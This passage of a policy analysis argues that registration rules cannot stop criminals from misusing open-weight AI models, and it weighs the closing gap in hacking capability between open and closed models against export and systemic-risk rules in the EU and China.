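Registration cannot control open-weight models' abilities that are dangerous even when only one person or group uses them. A criminal group that uses a downloaded model to attack companies needs no audience and would not register. Hardware costs are a weaker barrier for such a group, since it can rent servers or use a smaller model. Webster cites a US–UK analysis that rated recent top Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking, which may partly explain why Beijing has so far let companies publish them.

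That margin may not last long. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of capability, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in November. If the average gap held for hacking, an open-weight model could do the same by about March 2027, though the US–UK analysis suggests it would take longer.

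Once a model's weights are on Hugging Face, registering services cannot undo the release, so any rule meant to prevent it has to apply before the upload. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess them, and China's commerce ministry now requires registration before a company exports a listed technology. Indonesia and India have no equivalent in their platform rules, and citizens of both countries will be able to download the same weights.
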